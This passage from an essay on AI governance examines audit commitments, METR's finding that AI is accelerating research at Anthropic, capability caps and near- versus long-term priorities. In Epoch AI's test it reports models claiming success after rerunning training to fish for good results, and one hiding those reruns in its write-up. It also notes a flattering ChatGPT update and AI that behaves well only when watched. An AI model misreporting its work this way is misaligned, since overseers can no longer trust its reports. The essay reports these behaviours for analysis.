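- **Anticipation** means asking beforehand what might happen, such as a hospital using the software to justify employing fewer radiologists.
- **Reflexivity** means examining one's own assumptions and interests, including whether the team's income depends on a good result.
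- **Inclusion** means bringing in other people, such as patients and night-shift staff, early enough for them to affect the design.
- **Responsiveness** means changing course, or stopping, because of what the team has learned.

A company can hold workshops on the first three for years without changing a product. Outsiders can check responsiveness more easily, because it shows in what the company does.

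The three scholars had helped apply the method to a project on cooling the planet. In 2011 British researchers planned to spray water from a hose hanging from a balloon a kilometre up, to help find out whether people could release particles much higher in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The public bodies funding the work required the researchers to satisfy an independent panel first. The panel asked for more work on the project's social and ethical implications, and the funders postponed the test. The project's leader called it off in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application that created a possible conflict of interest.

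The water itself would have harmed nobody, so some people may see the cancellation as a loss, but it shows that the process could stop something.

### Who can stop the work?

That case suggests testing anyone's claim that AI work is responsible by asking who can stop the work, what they would have to observe to stop it, and whether anyone has done so.

The Swedish trial does well on the first two questions. Its researchers had planned a safety analysis partway through and set a minimum cancer detection rate for the AI group. When they looked at the first 80,033 women, the AI group's rate was above the minimum, so they had no reason to stop the trial.

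Driverless cars in California also pass the third test, because the state's motor vehicle department is outside the companies and has the legal power to act on what it finds. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path. The department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

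The power to delay or withdraw an AI system may be real even if nobody has used it. But an organisation that releases many systems will make some mistakes, so outsiders can reasonably expect it to delay a release or withdraw a version occasionally. If it does neither for several years, either its work is unusually good or nobody is willing to interrupt it.

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models become dangerous, give weaker answers. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal group advises on the risks, the company's leaders decide what to do, and a committee of the board oversees them. People inside a company know its models best and can act quickly, but they also stand to lose money and fall behind rivals if they stop work.

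The frameworks list some observations that should prompt action, though usually without a numerical limit on risk. OpenAI's 2025 version also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The practical argument for this is that one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But it means that an observation that would have delayed a release might no longer do so a month later.

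Companies have sometimes changed course. In 2025 several put extra safeguards on new models, which counts as responsiveness, although they still released the models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the system excessively flattering. This showed that the company could reverse a release, but the public had already encountered the problem, and OpenAI's safety framework had set no limit on flattery.

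### The 2026 audit commitments

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising to let outsiders examine their safety controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord had no dates, but the White House published some in December after its AI task force met the companies. The first two columns below follow the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the third adds a question each item leaves open.

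| Deadline | Commitment | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Can the team block a release? |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What may the auditor see, and who will read the findings? |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which dangers must the controls cover? |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides whether the standards are strict enough? |
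| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying | What happens if the committee finds a failure? |

The commitments identify several people who might object to a release, which is better than a general promise to be careful. But none of the five items gives these people the power to stop a release, or names a finding that would require the company to stop one. Stan also notes that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, release three models in the spring and receive the report in the autumn.

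President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and safety advocates reply that morally binding and enforceable are different things (The News International (2026), in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

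Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may conduct them. But the history of financial auditing supports her concern. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The December list includes no equivalent for AI.

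Defenders of the accord see it as a beginning. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. It also reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. Voluntary audits could help with that by showing which checks are practical before they become law. The commitments also impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, so little evidence is needed to justify adopting them.

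Public confidence is a doubtful aim for an audit. An auditor who finds a serious fault in a model ought to reduce confidence in it, at least until the company fixes the fault. Audits deserve the public's trust only if people would hear about bad results as well as good ones.

As of early December, none of the five deadlines has passed, so nobody can yet say whether the new arrangements have stopped anything. From February 2027, outsiders can ask each company whether its auditor examines models before release or only afterwards, and whether the auditor may publish an objection. The clearest sign that the commitments are binding would be a company delaying a profitable model because its auditor was not satisfied.

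## Whether near-term work brings general intelligence closer

The dominance argument for near-term AI work assumes that the work does not affect when general intelligence arrives. If the work does affect the timing, holding back can be the better choice.

### When the work changes the odds

In the earlier table, "near" meant that general intelligence arrives before people have safeguards for it, and the chance of that was 0.2 whatever anyone chose. Suppose the chance stays at 0.2 if people hold back but rises to 0.5 if they proceed:

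| | Value if near | Value if far | Chance of "near" | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −26 | +10 | 0.5 | −8 |
| Hold back | −30 | 0 | 0.2 | −6 |

The expected value of proceeding is now 0.5 × (−26) + 0.5 × 10 = −8, while that of holding back remains −6. Proceeding is still better by 4 if general intelligence is near and by 10 if it is far, but holding back is the better choice because it makes the near case, which has the worse outcomes, less likely.

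If proceeding makes the chance of "near" equal to q, its expected value is 10 − 36q. This equals −6, the expected value of not proceeding, when q is 16/36, or about 0.44. Proceeding is therefore better as long as it raises the chance from 0.2 to less than 0.44. This margin depends on how bad an early arrival would be. With −300 in place of −30, and −296 in place of −26, the break-even chance falls to about 0.23.

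A small project has little effect on the odds, but that alone doesn't justify it, because its benefits are small too. If a project does a thousandth as much good as the work in the table, it is worth doing only if it raises the chance of "near" by less than about 0.03 percentage points. The stroke software probably falls well below that limit, but a project of the same size that improved the training of large language models might exceed it.

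Somebody who would welcome an early arrival draws the opposite conclusion. Perhaps she thinks the safeguards will prove unnecessary, so she enters +30 for holding back if general intelligence is near and +34 for proceeding. With the chance fixed at 0.2, proceeding is ahead by 8.8, as before. If proceeding raises the chance to 0.5, it is ahead by 16 (22 against 6), so the effect on the odds gives her another reason to proceed. She and the person who wants to hold back disagree about the value of an early arrival, but neither can say that the work should proceed "regardless".

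### Routes from today's work to general intelligence

Capability spillover occurs when an advance made for a limited purpose also makes more general AI systems stronger. It can happen through methods, equipment, money or the use of AI in research.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, spread well beyond its first use. Google researchers published it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Safety research can spill over too, however good its motive. Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who wanted AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down, showed that a program could learn a task from people's judgments of which of two attempts was better. The same technique later helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT, which brought enormous investment into the field.

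Equipment can spread in the same way. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two graphics cards sold for video games to train an image-recognition network that easily beat its competitors. Gamers, who weren't trying to build general intelligence, had paid for the development of those chips.

Revenue is a more predictable route, because companies spend it on computing power for larger models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had so far in 2026 been growing eightfold a year. A hospital that subscribes to a general-purpose model adds a little to this revenue, even if it uses the model only to summarise patients' notes.

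The most direct route from near-term work to general intelligence is using AI to build better AI. A programming assistant is a near-term product that helps ordinary firms and also helps the engineers building its successor. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how much difference this made inside a leading company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had access to data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote the report's finding that the company had made as much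 progress on the benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

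The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. Unlike many research tasks, the tasks also had answers that a computer could mark. METR itself suggested that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better.

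Readers cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such capability spillover is plausible, since a rival could learn from a detailed account of what had worked.

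The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. One reason to give that judgment some weight is that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. Another is that it was willing to criticise its host, Anthropic, concluding that a risk report the company had published in August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of it, so the evidence might not persuade everyone who saw it.

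### What a doubled pace would imply

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Only the second has sped up. If better methods used to supply 60% of progress and computing power 40%, doubling the total means that methods must now supply 160 instead of 60, which is about 2.7 times as much. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
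2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, in the standard economic model that she uses, output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the output then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Her rough guess for the present is a factor of 10.

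Cotra observes that this is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is weak support, because the model is rough and the staff are giving impressions of their own speed. Every step also depends on METR's figure being right. If the true speed-up from AI is 1.3, the same steps give a factor of only about 2 or 3.

Her larger worry is that better models could speed up the work of building still better ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away. Simple extrapolations can fail, as Dreyfus's example of the climber shows, but the mechanism here is known, and METR looked for something that would stop it and found nothing.

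### Epoch AI's test of AI researchers

A month before METR reported, Epoch AI published a test with a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were asked to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Human researchers had recently published such a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

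By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost the same training many times and picked the best results, which makes a useless method look good, just as the highest of twenty dice rolls is usually a six. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up.

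Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, also failed to match it fully. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. So the models had difficulty carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

This test covers one invention, and its newest models are no longer the latest. However, an earlier study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, had a similar result. It reports two case studies in which AI agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

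### How far the findings conflict

METR estimated how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery alone. Both findings can be true, because a laboratory whose engineers finish a day's programming in an hour will move faster even if its AI has never produced a good idea. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

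Epoch AI's test is harder to reconcile with Cotra's factor of 10. If people must check every result because the models' reports are exaggerated, the checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. A tenfold gain is still possible if researchers mostly delegate work that is quick to check, such as code they can test by running it. It is less plausible for deciding which experiments are worth doing. The two results also suggest different outcomes for the next year, since a process that still needs human judgment at every step may speed up and then level off.

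METR's finding matters more for the "regardless" claim. The claim becomes harder to defend as soon as near-term products speed up work on general intelligence, which can happen long before AI can do research alone. Even the cautious figure of 1.4 for the overall acceleration would be enough to call the claim into question.

But AI could also speed up work on safeguards, so faster progress does not necessarily make "near" more likely. Suppose that at the old pace adequate safeguards are eight years away and general intelligence is ten. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research alone, general intelligence arrives in five years, three years before the safeguards. If it doubles the pace of both, the safeguards take four years and still arrive first. Safety researchers can use the same programming assistants as everyone else, but legislatures and treaty negotiators cannot get through ten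 years of debate in five just because laboratories are moving faster.

To tell which case applies, outsiders would need to know how a company divides its effort. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The computing figures would be especially useful if they separated safety work from the rest. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities useful for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

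### The cost of delay

If near-term work does bring general intelligence closer, some people think that is the best reason to continue it. About 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that better science might cure. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he trained as a biologist and moved to AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medicine. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman mention treatments for diseases and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

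Delaying AI work also delays knowledge. Without AI, mathematicians might have waited decades for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That kind of delay is less serious than a delay in medicine, because mathematicians could still have found the proof later, while a treatment that arrives late can't help a patient who has already died.

The argument from present patients should be weighed against the risk of catastrophe. On the very optimistic assumption that general intelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths. With a little over 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.7 of a percentage point would save about as many lives in expectation. If general intelligence would prevent only a quarter of deaths, a reduction of 0.2 of a point would be enough. Whether a year of safety work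 would achieve this is a factual question. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that another year would not reduce it, can reasonably conclude that delay loses more lives than it saves.

Patients who need stroke software today can be helped without general intelligence. Their need is a good reason to build that software but a much weaker reason to build a larger language model, unless the model would do something for them that a narrower tool cannot.

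The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* is the best-known account of what delay would lose. If people eventually settled other star systems, they could support so many lives that each second of delay loses about 100 trillion potential lives, even on a conservative estimate that counts only biological humans. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than hurrying. The stars will last for billions of years, so even a delay of millions of years would waste only a small fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

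That exchange rate assumes that people who survive the present danger will have a very long future. David Thorstad challenged this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in this century and every later one, its future will last only about four centuries on average. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% then adds about five years to that average, instead of ten million. Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion can reply that the risk may fall sharply once people have learned to control AI. They may be right, but that is a forecast, and Thorstad's point is that they have to defend it.

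Other critics reject the idea that failing to create people is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom anticipated this objection in 2003, writing that those who care only about people already alive would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. On those figures alone, building it would lengthen the average life even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

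So the result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400, which nobody has measured. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A patient facing risky surgery can often wait while the surgeons improve, and few people would refuse a short wait that cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Bostrom accepts this and examines how long to wait. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before using it fully. This plan needs somebody who can recognise the right moment to pause and make everyone do so.

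### Stopping or capping general systems

Amodei thinks much of AI's danger depends on how people build it, so it is a mistake to ask only whether to build it. His company, Anthropic, will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

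The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations lay between the start of self-improvement and extreme capabilities, the waits would add only twelve weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. He had criticised Amodei's earlier proposal as slowing to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate.

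The comparison is strongest in showing that a slower car still goes over the edge if the driver never sees it. Slowing AI development likewise helps only if people use the time to build better safeguards and better ways to test whether they work. Six weeks spent on alignment could do some good, much more than two weeks in which a company merely waits.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a rising cap on superintelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the proposal's two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that companies should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. He calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the thresholds are definite and somebody checks the safeguards. Otherwise, a company could raise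 the limit whenever it was ready to pass it.

The proposal needs a measure of how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. The "loss" that researchers usually report is the logarithm of perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a member of METR who prefers it to a limit on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

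In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code through reinforcement learning. Companies could easily game it. And a limit on the first stage would push them to put more effort into the second.

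Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports part of Kaplan's objection. Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the pace of the best such models. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A year's progress would then take about two years, or between 1.3 and 2.9 given the uncertainty. That delay might still be well worth having if safeguards need the extra year, but the cap would only slow progress, so people who want general systems to stop improving would need something stricter.

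Supporters of a cap can point out that hospitals could keep everything they already use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adopt a technology, most of the benefit of existing models is still to come, and a cap would not prevent it. They oppose drastic restrictions, but their account of slow adoption suggests that a cap would do less harm in the short term. The long-term harm could be large if only more capable systems can find certain cures.

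### Building selectively

Many people would rather choose between kinds of AI work than continue or stop all of it. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a principle of this kind, differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. To see its appeal, suppose that narrow and protective tools alone bring half the benefit of all near-term work and leave the chance that general intelligence is near at 0.2. Their value is then +5 if it is far away and −28 if it is near. Their expected value is 0.2 × (−28) + 0.8 × 5 = −1.6, better than the −6 for holding back and the −8 for doing everything. Doing everything is better than these tools alone only if it keeps the chance of "near" below about 0.32.

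Somebody then has to decide which work qualifies, and the routes described earlier suggest three questions to ask about a project. Could others use its methods to improve general systems? Does it fund such systems? Does it help the people who build them? The ratings below are rough judgments, since nobody has measured spillover across projects like these.

| Near-term work | Main way it could strengthen general systems | Likely spillover |
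|---|---|---|
| A trial of whether existing stroke software helps patients | Hardly any | Very low |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Hardly any | Very low |
| A new scan reader built with established methods | A few purchases of AI chips | Low |
| A medical assistant that runs on a leading language model | Revenue for the model's maker | Moderate |
| A better method of training language models | Companies apply it to their largest models | High |
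| A programming assistant | Revenue, and faster AI research | High |

The method in Epoch AI's test belongs near the bottom of the table because its purpose is to improve language models. Programming assistants belong there too. A bank may use one only to repair its payment system, but METR's findings suggest that the same kind of tool is helping Anthropic build the tool's successors.

The work in the middle of the table is the hardest to govern. Developers can now build many specialised tools most cheaply by adapting a general model, so a hospital that buys a narrow product may be paying for a general one. Protective work can have the same problem. A program that finds flaws in a power company's software has to be very good at reading code, and people can use that skill to write new AI systems or to break into old ones. A defender may still be right to build it, but its spillover can be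 large even though its purpose is protective.

Developers can reduce spillover through the methods they choose. The stroke team could adapt a small existing model instead of commissioning a larger one, and publish its patients' outcomes. If it discovered a training technique that also improved language models, deciding whether to publish the details would be harder, because they would help AI companies as well as other hospitals.

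## Which work makes sense whether general intelligence is near or far

Near-term work competes for money and staff with work on AI's long-term risks, even when it does nothing to hasten general intelligence. Andrew Ng compared those risks to overpopulation on Mars, which implies that today's problems should come first. But work that helps with both doesn't require choosing between them, so which comes first matters less if there is plenty of such work.

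### Presentists and futurists

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls people who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI "presentists" and people who want it to go to AI that could radically transform the world "futurists." Most AI researchers are presentists because they like problems they can test, and some worry that talk of distant machines will make others respect them less. Some futurists want to build a machine that can think about anything. Others believe that all lives count equally, including those of people who will live centuries from now, and conclude that whatever could alter the whole future matters more than almost anything happening today. Baum found it ironic that the same principle also leads people to oppose racial bias in the software that courts use.

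Each faction includes people who care about AI's effects on society and people who care mainly about the technology. Baum wanted to divide the field along that line instead, and made three proposals for the people who care about society, whatever timeline they have in mind.

He wanted researchers to expect each other to aim at social benefit. He thinks such norms last, as norms against slavery and racism have, so researchers who learn to worry about biased software will still worry when AI is far more powerful. But bad norms can last too. AI researchers avoided speculating about the future for decades, and someone who keeps that habit could be conscientious about bias but unprepared for anything new.

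He also wanted more technical research that applies to any AI. An earlier article, Baum (2016), gives the example of harmful side effects. A drone built to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not physically attack people. These problems may need different solutions, because engineers can test a drone and correct it, whereas a superintelligence might behave well only while people are watching.

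The remaining proposal is about government. Officials who write rules for self-driving cars learn how AI works and whom to ask about it, which should help them with later systems. Baum also repeats a suggestion that laws use general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that they outlast changes in technology. A law that vague might last, but a company could claim to be obeying it whatever it built. His suggestion of lasting institutions is better. California's motor vehicle department could suspend Cruise's permits in 2023 because it already existed and had the power to do so.

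Baum thinks it will often help to emphasise near-term AI, since researchers and politicians are more interested in it. The public may be too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, while concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. A campaign could win supporters by emphasising these harms, but people who join to protect jobs have not agreed to fund research on controlling superhuman machines.

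*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) gives each side a reason to follow the other's work. Research directions, policies and collaborations started now could significantly affect the long term, so futurists should care about them. Presentists could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans. The stroke team, for instance, would like to know when general-purpose systems might replace its software.

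### Four differences behind "near" and "long"

In 2016 Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey showing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superhuman AI was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, use this exchange to show how the idea of two camps leads people to answer arguments nobody made. They think "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how well people understand the problem, and how bad it could be.

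Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, is a good test of the scheme because people recommend it for both present and future systems:

| Dimension | Towards one end | Towards the other |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A scan reader that hospitals already use | A model better than experts at most work |
| Impacts | A radiologist catches a wrong reading this week | Inspectors still use the method in thirty years |
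| Certainty | The scan reader relies on a label that one hospital prints on its scans | A model may be hiding its aims from its makers |
| Extremity | Some patients get the wrong treatment | People permanently lose control of AI |

Each dimension is a spectrum, and a project can be at different points on each. A method developed on today's scan reader could have effects for decades, which makes it near-term by capabilities and long-term by impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected this combination. Their own examples are whether present algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and whether AI that needs a lot of personal data is changing what people expect of privacy. They say most of their research is of this kind, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the gap they describe is real.

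The scheme also shows that "interpretability" covers more than one activity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that ethics researchers have mostly studied explanations of automated decisions, including whether people can act on them. For example, someone refused a loan by a bank's software needs to know what she could change. Safety researchers have mostly tried to work out which internal parts of a model produce its behaviour. That might eventually help the loan applicant, but she can't use a list of internal parts today. Funders who want interpretability work to serve both purposes have to request both kinds of research.

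### What two opposed groups agreed on

In July 2025, people from the groups behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised not to find any. Their joint essay in Asterisk that November set out shared policies as well as shared forecasts. They hoped for laws that people could support "regardless of the particular AI timeline that we may be in". This is the "regardless" claim again, applied to particular measures, so it can be checked one measure at a time:

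| Shared policy | If general intelligence is two years away | If it is fifty years away |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research, and build controls that work even if alignment fails | Only methods that are nearly ready will help | There is time for deeper research, but today's methods may not suit later systems |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on its own | Urgent | Still right for unreliable systems, with reviews as they improve |
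| Require transparency and independent audits, and protect whistleblowers | Has to rely on existing auditors and simple rules | Useful many times over if the rules keep up |
| Build technical expertise in government | Governments have to borrow experts now | Governments can train their own, but may lose interest |
| Help AI spread through the economy | Brings few of the benefits in time | Brings decades of benefits |
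| Watch for rapid AI progress in secret | Urgent | Cheap to continue, though it may find nothing for years |

Most of the policies make sense whether general intelligence is near or far, although a government would carry them out differently in each case. Spreading AI is the weakest of them if general intelligence is two years away. The two groups make good arguments for it: people learn what AI can and cannot do by using it, and defenders can use it against cyberattacks. They also say they do not want to ram AI into everything as fast as possible. But sales of general-purpose models help pay for larger ones, so this policy could bring general intelligence closer, and being useful in both cases is not enough to justify it. A government could avoid much of this problem by helping hospitals adopt narrow tools before it subsidises subscriptions to the leading language models.

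Transparency has a similar difficulty. The joint essay says the public should learn quickly about new capabilities and safety techniques, but when METR assessed Anthropic, the company removed evidence that it said could speed up its rivals. Companies could publish test results and safety incidents in full and show their training methods only to auditors. That would keep most of the benefit to the public, though outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

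The groups also agree on some policies for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one of several helpful methods of control. *AI 2027* predicts that the other methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Both sides can support the same research fund but disagree about whether it should get ten million dollars or ten billion. They also differ over secret progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, but they still want governments to watch for it, which is reasonable because watching takes little effort compared with the harm that missing it could do.

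### Safety measures ready at short notice

A safety plan that takes twenty years to complete won't help if general intelligence arrives in two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's response to this problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of measures that a company can easily add to the way it already builds models. One is monitoring, in which a program that needs little computing power checks a model's output and sends the most suspicious cases for closer review. Another is limiting what the model can access, as a firm might with an employee it did not fully trust.

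These measures can reduce harm even if developers fail to give the model the right aims. Many also help now against people who try to misuse existing models, so the effort is not wasted if general intelligence is far away.

However, quick measures may be weaker. Shah and colleagues say that other approaches could offer more robust theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. Suppose monitoring would prevent a fifth of the expected harm whenever general intelligence arrived, while a theoretical guarantee would take fifteen years to develop and then prevent three fifths. The guarantee is worth 0.6 times the chance that general intelligence takes longer than fifteen years, so monitoring is better only if that chance is below one third. On the expert panel's forecast, the chance is well above one half, which favours the guarantee. Monitoring is the better choice for somebody who expects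 general intelligence before 2030. A large company can pay for both, but it still needs a forecast to decide how much to spend on each.

The "anytime" plan also covers fewer cases than its name suggests. If progress stalls, Shah and colleagues expect their plan to fail gracefully, because there will be less danger to prevent. But if engineers build general intelligence by quite different methods, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate and the company will have to fundamentally rethink its approach. The measures mainly protect against general intelligence that arrives early and is built by present methods. They also protect nobody until a company decides to use them, and a company that could add a safeguard within a week may not be willing to delay a product by a week to do it.

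### Whether the two concerns compete

Presentists often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* responds to this complaint and quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Whether such talk draws attention away from present harms is a factual question, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

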